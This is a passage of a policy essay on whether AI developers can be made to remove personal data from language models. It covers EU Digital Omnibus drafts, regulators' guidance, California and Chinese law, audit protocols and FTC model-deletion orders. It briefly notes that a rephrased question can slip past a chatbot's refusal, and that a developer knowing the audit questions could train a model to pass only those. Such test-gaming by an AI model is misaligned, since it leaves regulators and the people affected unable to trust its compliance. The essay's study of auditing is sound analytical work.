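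The member states' governments discussed several revisions in the Council of the European Union. Recital 33 of the Council's February 2026 compromise gives one main example of disproportionate effort, when removing memorized data "would require re-engineering the AI system or AI model". A later draft, dated 27 May, limited the exception to "incidental and residual" data and excluded anything that users type into prompts (Council of the European Union, 2026). Developers would also have to check regularly that their protective measures work and document the results.

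The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Council's rule for sensitive data in much the same terms. Companies may hold such data only if it is incidental and residual, and must delete any they find.

| Version | What a company must do with sensitive data it finds | When it may protect the data instead |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, November 2025, and Council draft, February 2026 | Remove it | Removal takes disproportionate effort |
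| Council draft, May 2026 | Erase it | Erasure is impossible or takes manifestly disproportionate effort |
| Council position, October 2026, as Cornelißen summarises it | Delete it | Deletion is technically impossible |

If Cornelißen's summary is complete, the October text is much stricter than the earlier drafts because it excuses a company only when compliance is impossible. Retraining a model without a few documents is expensive but technically possible, so a company could have cited the cost as a reason not to retrain under the earlier drafts, but not under the October text.

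None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The two institutions must then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help, and any of the wording could change.

### What the clause would mean for a model

The clause covers only special category data, which doesn't include criminal convictions. If the newspaper had also reported that Marrendal was treated for a gambling addiction, the new rule would apply to the treatment, because it is health data, but not to the conviction, even if both were in the same sentence. The February and May drafts leave Article 17 unchanged, so Marrendal could still request erasure of either fact. But the developer might find it easier to defend its handling of the addiction data, because the new exception would make it lawful to hold that data under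 certain conditions.

How much effort removal takes depends on what counts as removal. BLADE took 13 minutes to make a small model unlearn 20 invented authors, which is clearly not a disproportionate effort, but a short training run on the deleted text largely reversed the effect. If the law requires that nobody can recover the addiction from the weights, the developer might have to retrain the model, which seems to be what the drafts mean by re-engineering. A regulator would rarely need the alternative of protecting the data if it accepted BLADE's result as removal, but would need it for nearly every request if it insisted on erasure.

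An exception based on effort also favours companies whose models are hard to change. A company that kept facts about people in an external database could delete the entry about Marrendal's treatment at once, so it would have no excuse for keeping it. A competitor that trained the same fact into billions of weights could say that removal was too difficult. Regulators could reduce this problem by expecting a careful developer to have used such databases or removable modules from the start, but the drafts mention neither.

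The alternative would require more of developers than a filter on names. The May draft would protect sensitive data from being "used to produce outputs", which seems to cover more than a model stating the data. It would apply to a model that ranks Marrendal last because of her addiction without mentioning it, so a developer would need to test how the model treats her as well as what it states about her.

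Developers that publish their models' weights would find it hard to comply with the ban on making data available to third parties. If the weights contain someone's diagnosis, publishing them arguably makes the diagnosis available to everyone who downloads them. A company that offers only a chat service could comply much more easily.

### Arguments over the Omnibus

Supporters mainly argue that the exception matches how companies already build models. The industry group EAIF (2026) welcomes it for this reason but thinks the safeguards contain a paradox, because a company has to search for sensitive data to remove it, and searching also counts as processing. For instance, to check that a model doesn't reveal Marrendal's addiction, the developer has to keep her name and the addiction together in a test file. This is a real problem, but lawmakers could solve it by expressly allowing such searches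 and restricting who can see the results.

In comments to the Council of the European Union, Latvia objected that a special exception for AI undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. Denmark, by contrast, saw little real simplification left for AI after the changes to the clause on sensitive data, according to the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council for giving more power of interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

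Privacy groups dislike the package as a whole. The digital rights network EDRi recommended rejecting the Omnibus entirely in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), though it was pleased that the February compromise had apparently dropped a narrower definition of personal data. Under that definition, information wouldn't be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person. The October position keeps the existing definition but adds an article under which data with the names replaced by codes isn't personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone. This is close to the Court's reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*.

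The sharpest criticism concerns another article, which would let companies process ordinary personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of their "legitimate interest". In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems calls this "a digital expropriation of Europeans" and argues that AI companies' profits would usually prevail over people's rights. Cornelißen reads the article more mildly, because companies already rely on legitimate interest and would still have to weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. The October text confirms the right to object, but noyb says this right would apply anyway.

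This dispute affects erasure, because under Article 17 a successful objection obliges the company to delete the data. Marrendal would gain from this only if the company can carry out the deletion. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the right to object as largely theoretical once a model has been trained, since there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. That is a fair description of the model people use today, but it is too pessimistic about documents, which a company can leave out when it trains its next model.

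Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position. Rudl reports that Germany had wanted the Commission to first assess the effects of changing the cookie rules, and Cornelißen reports that Germany was worried about trade secrets. Neither reason suggests that Germany wanted stricter rules for removing data from models, and noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the article on legitimate interest.

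### What regulators ask of developers now

While the Omnibus is under negotiation, regulators are interpreting the existing law. In July 2026 the EDPB published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The guidelines focus on the time before training, when developers should set precise criteria for what they collect, avoid websites that typically contain certain kinds of personal data, and filter or anonymise the rest. For the model itself, the summary recommends measures against memorization, repetition of training data and attacks, but it doesn't mention removing someone's data from a trained model.

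The Board also suggests a way to excuse leftover sensitive data without a new law. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice considered search engines, which can't check every page they index for sensitive information. It held that the ban on processing such data applies to them only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks them to remove a link. The Board thinks this reasoning can be relevant to a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally, if it has taken measures to prevent the data's collection and spread. It wants each case assessed separately.

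*GC and Others* may help Marrendal more than the Omnibus would, because the Court's reasoning covered criminal convictions as well as special category data. A search engine that receives a request about an old conviction has to weigh factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the time that has passed and the person's role in public life. By analogy, a developer might be excused for having collected the newspaper article unknowingly, but it could no longer claim ignorance once Marrendal had written to it.

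Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, covers five years of advising companies about AI. The advice is voluntary for companies and is meant to influence products before they process anyone's data. The report's observations on AI have separate sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on erasure. Like the Board's guidelines, the report fits the view that developers should act before training to keep a model from learning facts about people. It gives little guidance to someone whose data is already in a model.

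### California and China

California has answered the question about weights more directly. Under AB 1008, in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information". It is enough that the system can produce the information, so nobody has to decide whether a token or a weight relates to a person.

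The word "capable" leaves open how hard someone may have to try to extract the information. If a rephrased question gets past a chatbot's refusal, the system can clearly output Marrendal's conviction. It is less clear whether a system counts as capable if it outputs the conviction only after further training. A developer could also argue that its filters are part of the system, so a chatbot with perfect filters holds no personal information, regardless of what its weights contain.

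Even if Marrendal lived in California and won this argument, she would probably lose her case. The state's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and this developer got Marrendal's information from a newspaper. The law also doesn't count lawfully available government records, or information from widely distributed media, as personal information. California recognises that a model can hold personal information but gives her little power to have this fact removed.

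Under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company that finds deletion technically difficult has to stop processing the information except to store it and keep it secure. The EU's drafts would similarly let a company keep data that it can't remove, but the Chinese rule seems stricter for a model in use, because answering questions involves more than storing weights. The developer would have to show that the model no longer uses Marrendal's conviction when it answers.

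Separate Chinese rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and correct the problem through measures such as training the model further. This duty applies only once the model has produced the content, so it wouldn't help a person whose information is in the weights but has never appeared in an answer.

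## Whether a duty not to know could be defined and enforced

"Duty not to know" isn't an established legal term, and none of these laws uses it. It describes the obligation Marrendal wants, which is that a model neither disclose a fact about her nor hold any recoverable knowledge of it. To create such a duty, lawmakers would have to decide what it forbids and how to prove that a developer had broken it. People already have some similar duties towards each other, but few require anyone to forget.

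### Duties not to know among people

Under the UK's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become "spent" after a period that depends on the sentence. For most jobs, the applicant can then answer questions as if the conviction had never happened, and an employer may know about it but can't lawfully treat it as a reason to reject them.

Law firms set up information barriers when some of their lawyers hold confidential information that would matter to another client. Lawyers on one side can't open the other side's files or discuss the case with the lawyers there. The barrier restricts access to the information, but the firm as a whole still has it.

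Courts come closer to producing real ignorance, because a judge who rules evidence inadmissible before a trial can keep the jurors from ever hearing it. If a witness mentions it anyway, the judge can only tell the jurors to disregard it, and nobody can check whether they do. Filtering an article out of the training data is like the pretrial ruling, while training a model to stay silent about it is more like the instruction to disregard.

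Basu (2022) argues in *The Importance of Forgetting* that people sometimes have a moral duty to forget. She distinguishes no-trace forgetting, which erases a memory, from archival forgetting, which makes it harder to retrieve, and siloing, which keeps it out of a person's reasoning. The early US juvenile courts aimed for no-trace forgetting when they destroyed records so that childhood offences wouldn't follow people into adulthood. Erasing records became much harder once the authorities shared them with schools and social services, because each agency had its own copy and rules.

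Basu's argument starts from people's interest in shaping their own identity. People change, and someone who holds on to an outdated story about them can wrong them even without acting on it. The duty can give way to stronger reasons, such as the public's interest in learning about misconduct. Basu's most specific rule covers information obtained by violating someone's privacy. That rule doesn't clearly apply to Marrendal, because the newspaper presumably reported her trial lawfully. The argument about identity fits Marrendal's case better, since her conviction is more than 20 years old and the newspaper has taken the article down.

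The main objection is that people can't forget on command, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Basu replies that we hold people responsible for many things they don't fully control. She also thinks people have some indirect control over forgetting. In some experiments, for example, participants forgot lists of words when told to.

For language models, any duty would fall on the developer. A developer may be unable to remove a fact reliably from existing weights, but it chose the training documents and will choose those for the next model. The objection therefore has some force against a duty to make an existing model forget a fact, but much less against a duty to keep that fact out of future models.

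Someone could also object that forgetting is unnecessary if a person can remember a fact without letting it influence them. Basu accepts that there might then be no duty to forget, but adds that such a person would in effect be treating the fact as forgotten. *Political Forgetting* (2026) similarly defines forgetting in public life as a coordinated reduction in an issue's prominence. This supports the view that silence is enough, provided that the model also doesn't use the fact and someone can verify that it doesn't.

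### Outputs, weights or process

Lawmakers could write the duty in terms of what a model outputs, what its weights contain or how the developer trains it.

A duty about outputs would forbid the system from revealing or using the conviction. Anyone who can chat with the system could look for violations. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name. In tests with 303 EU residents, GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 personal features with at least 60% accuracy, but these included sex and native language, which a name often suggests. Accuracy across all features was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their background and 28.4% for the others.

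A correct answer doesn't prove that the model learned anything about the person, because the model could have guessed. A full date of birth is better evidence than an answer like "fraud", which is much easier to guess. A random guess at the date has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right.

Enforcement that relied on people testing models for facts about themselves would also miss some of the most sensitive facts. Respondents to a separate survey were most concerned about their phone numbers, medical conditions and home addresses, but fewer than 3% of the tool's users chose to test phone numbers or medical conditions.

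A duty about weights would require that nobody can recover the conviction even with full access to the model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) calls checks of this kind parametric verification, as opposed to behavioural verification, which looks only at responses. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes comparing a model's internal representations before and after a deletion to separate the information that unlearning removed from the information that both versions share. The auditor needs the old version for this, but a developer that takes deletion seriously should have destroyed it. Since no test can rule out every method of recovery, the law would have to specify which tests a model must pass.

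A duty about process would require the developer to exclude the newspaper article from future training data, retrain by a deadline and keep records of both. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) makes a similar distinction between structural methods, which build removal into the way a developer trains, and empirical ones. A regulator could search the dataset for Marrendal's name, which is much easier than searching billions of weights. But the conviction could still enter the next model through a forum thread that the search missed, and a dishonest developer could forge its logs.

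| Duty | Who can check it | How the check can go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Anyone with a chat window | A lucky guess looks like knowledge, or a new wording gets past the filter | Repeated questions, which are cheap |
| Weights | An auditor with full access | A probe learns to guess, or an untested method recovers the fact | Specialist staff, control tests and short training runs |
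| Process | A regulator with the data and logs | Another document states the fact, or the log is false | Record-keeping and retraining |

A developer can fulfil the duty about process more reliably than the others, and it would cost little extra if the deadline matched the developer's usual schedule for training new models. However, the law would have to require a new pretraining run, because a model built on the old weights could still contain information about the conviction. Marrendal would need a duty about outputs in the meantime. The duty about weights is closest to her request, but it depends most on the quality of the tests.

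### Testing one request

Suppose the law includes a duty about model weights and Marrendal complains to a regulator. The regulator confirms her identity and records the fact as a person, a property and a value (Ilse Marrendal, convicted of, fraud). *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) uses this format for WikiMem, a collection of test sentences covering 243 properties, including "convicted of". The regulator has to restrict access to the case file because it links her name to the crime.

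The regulator then decides how much access the auditor gets. The developer in this example has published its weights, so the auditor gets the weights and permission to train a copy.

The auditor chooses the questions and the threshold before running any test, and these choices can greatly change the result. Staufer counted a fact as memorized only if the model ranked the right answer above 100 alternatives in all 11 wordings of a sentence. By this rule, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights had memorized 38.8% of the tested facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. When one successful wording was enough, the figure for well-known people was above 80% for every property. The looser rule seems more appropriate for Marrendal, because an employer needs only one wording that works, but it gives a model more chances to guess correctly.

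The auditor uses 11 wordings and a list of 20 offences, and runs three tests:

1. Measure how strongly the model associates Marrendal with fraud compared with the other offences.
2. Ask about her past 200 times and count the answers that mention fraud.
3. Train a copy briefly on other people's convictions, then repeat the first test.

Staufer's score for the first test can be simplified to

score = average surprise at "fraud" after similar names − surprise at "fraud" after "Ilse Marrendal"

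where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the word. The full formula also includes a generic subject, "this person", but this cancels out at the setting Staufer used. If the surprise is 3.4 after similar names and 2.5 after Marrendal's, the score is 0.9, so the model considers fraud about 2.5 times as likely for her. The auditor calculates this for every offence and records how far fraud is ahead of the next one.

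That lead means little without a comparison. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, used 100 invented names as a baseline for people a model has never seen. In the same group's tests, the models' answers were generally more consistent for famous people, but the models also made confident guesses about people who don't exist, such as that someone was ambidextrous. The auditor therefore invents 999 bookkeepers at haulage firms, with names about as unusual as Marrendal's, and gives them the same tests. If only one of them has a larger lead for fraud than she does, the chance of a result this extreme from a model that knows nothing about her is

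(1 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.2%

With three tests, the auditor sets the threshold for each at 0.33%, which limits the chance of any false finding to about 1% at most. Marrendal's result is below the threshold, so the auditor finds that the model still holds recoverable information about her conviction.

If no test reaches the threshold, the auditor has to find out how often the tests detect convictions that a model holds. The auditor could run them on 200 people whose trials the same newspaper covered in articles that are still in the training data. The model may not have learned some of these convictions, so this would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, which may be too low. The table assumes a 50% chance, before testing, that the model holds Marrendal's conviction and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

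| Detection rate | Chance that the model holds it after a positive result | Chance that the model holds it after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 41% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |

At a detection rate of 30%, a negative result is only weak evidence that the developer has complied, so the auditor should report it as inconclusive.

The basic test takes little computing time. With 11 wordings, 20 offences and 1,000 names, the auditor has to score 220,000 sentences. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) needed 0.033 seconds to score a record in experiments on models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. At that speed, the basic test would take about two hours on one graphics processor. Larger models would take longer, and the other two tests would add more time, but the auditor could reuse the invented bookkeepers for similar requests.

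### How the finding could be wrong

The developer could fail the tests unfairly if another person named Ilse Marrendal has a fraud conviction, or if the invented people are a poor comparison. Gulati and Wunder show how much a poor comparison can distort a score. They fine-tuned a model on passages from books, then trained a second copy without some of those passages. A test that compared the omitted passages with other unseen text should have scored about 0.5 on the second copy, the score for guessing. It scored 0.257 because the other text came from a different group of books. When the researchers replaced that text with unused passages from the same group as the omitted ones, the score rose to 0.523.

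They conclude that auditors should first check a test on a model that is certain not to have trained on the data. Nobody has such a copy of a large commercial model, but auditors could at least try the protocol on real, consenting people who appear nowhere online. If many more than 1% of them failed, the invented names would probably be the problem.

The developer could also pass when it shouldn't. If it knows the 11 wordings in advance, it can train the model to do well on those alone. A badly damaged model might pass too. In one series of experiments by Gulati and Wunder, four of seven settings of an unlearning method based on gradient ascent scored close to guessing on average, which looks like successful forgetting. But perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, had risen at least twelvefold on material the models were supposed to keep. The auditor should therefore also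 check that the model still knows Marrendal's job and can answer ordinary questions.

Gulati and Wunder required each unlearned model to pass every check at once. In the experiments where their test was valid, none of the settings they tried for three unlearning methods passed them all. This suggests that a strict duty about weights would be hard to meet with current methods. However, they used small models and short fine-tuning runs, so the result doesn't show that these methods always fail.

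### Who should have to prove it

Marrendal would usually lose if she had to prove that the model holds her conviction, because she has neither access to the model's weights nor the money for an audit. But no developer could meet a requirement to prove that no method could ever recover it. Under a fairer rule, Marrendal would first provide some evidence, such as a chatbot's answer or a copy of the article in a public training dataset. The developer would then have to pay for an independent audit and disclose the audit's detection rate along with its result.

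Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, also argue that developers owe people evidence of deletion. Their measure is the average of

log(probability before unlearning) − log(probability after unlearning)

over the words of an answer. If the probability of "fraud" falls from 40% to 0.1%, the gap is about 6. A developer can show that it acted on a request if the gap is large for deleted answers and close to zero for the rest. None of the eleven unlearning methods that Tiwary and colleagues tested on 20 of TOFU's invented authors provided this evidence while also forgetting well, keeping other knowledge and hiding which data had been deleted.

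Such evidence shows that an answer has become less likely, not that the fact is gone. The solution that Tiwary and colleagues propose, for example, has the original model draft each reply and a filter reject drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. This could satisfy a duty about outputs, but the original weights, which still contain Marrendal's conviction, remain in use.

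Regulators also need a way to deal with developers that unlearn as little as they can without being caught. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which the developer decides how thoroughly to unlearn and the regulator decides how many tests to run. Both sides do better when the regulator announces the number of tests in advance, because the announcement commits it to running them. The regulator may also need fewer tests as unlearning requests increase, since developers then unlearn less thoroughly and are easier to catch.

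These conclusions rest on mathematical guarantees that don't hold for large language models, so they are only suggestive. The game also treats a single failed test as a violation. If each test had a 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent developer would have a 39% chance of failing at least one of 50 independent tests. A regulator could still follow the advice about openness by publishing the number of tests and the thresholds while keeping the exact questions secret.

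### Released weights and orders to delete a model

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a finding in Marrendal's favour can't be enforced on every copy. The developer can take down its own copy, ask others to do the same and leave the article out of the next model. For open models, a duty about weights would therefore work best as a condition of release. It would protect people whose information falls into a category that the developer tests in advance, but not someone who complains later. Deleting the model is the strongest remedy, but *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody knows how the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would treat a company that had openly released a model it later had to delete.

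The FTC began ordering companies to delete models in 2019, when it told the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy any algorithms derived from Facebook data it had collected deceptively. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, counts at least nine more settlements with such terms. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had kept pictures from people who had deactivated their accounts. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, it had to delete the models it had developed with its users' photos and videos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, received a similar order over a weight-loss app that had collected children's health data. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this case the most famous so far.

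The order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further. The FTC objected to how Rite Aid had used another company's facial recognition system. The order required Rite Aid to delete the data involved and any models derived from it, and to ask third parties that had received the data to do the same. A similar requirement could help Marrendal if other companies had built products on the developer's model, though they might not comply.

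The FTC doesn't appear to have ordered anyone to delete a large language model. CyberScoop's *Forcing companies to delete their algorithms* mentions one only as a hypothetical target. Such an order looks less likely than it did a few years ago. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said deletions of data and algorithms are seen as "the more extreme measures", according to Hughes and Whitford (2026) in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. A settlement with the dating service OkCupid, released the same day, required no deletion. In December 2025, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against the generative AI company Rytr because it unduly burdened innovation, according to Ensor and Feldman (2026) in *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*.

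Supporters of model deletion worry about deterrence. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that if a company that gets caught only has to delete the source files, it keeps the abilities it gained from them and may decide that breaking the rules is worth the risk. Lee replies that deleting a model often punishes the wrong people, because other businesses may depend on the model while the company responsible may lose very little.

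Deleting a whole model because of Marrendal's conviction would be disproportionate. One newspaper article adds almost nothing to a model's value, so the developer has made no real profit from it, and millions of people may use the model. The case for deletion would be much stronger if the developer had ignored thousands of requests or kept training on data it had promised to exclude. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* suggests that unlearning could in principle be a more precise alternative, but a regulator could accept it only if an audit like Marrendal's gave a reliable result.

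European regulators also have milder options, including fines and temporary limits on processing, according to *What Happens If an AI Model Is Developed With Unlawfully Processed Personal Data* (2024). In Marrendal's case, a regulator could order the developer to block the conviction in its own chatbot immediately, exclude every known document about it from the next pretraining run, and pay a fine for each month past the deadline.
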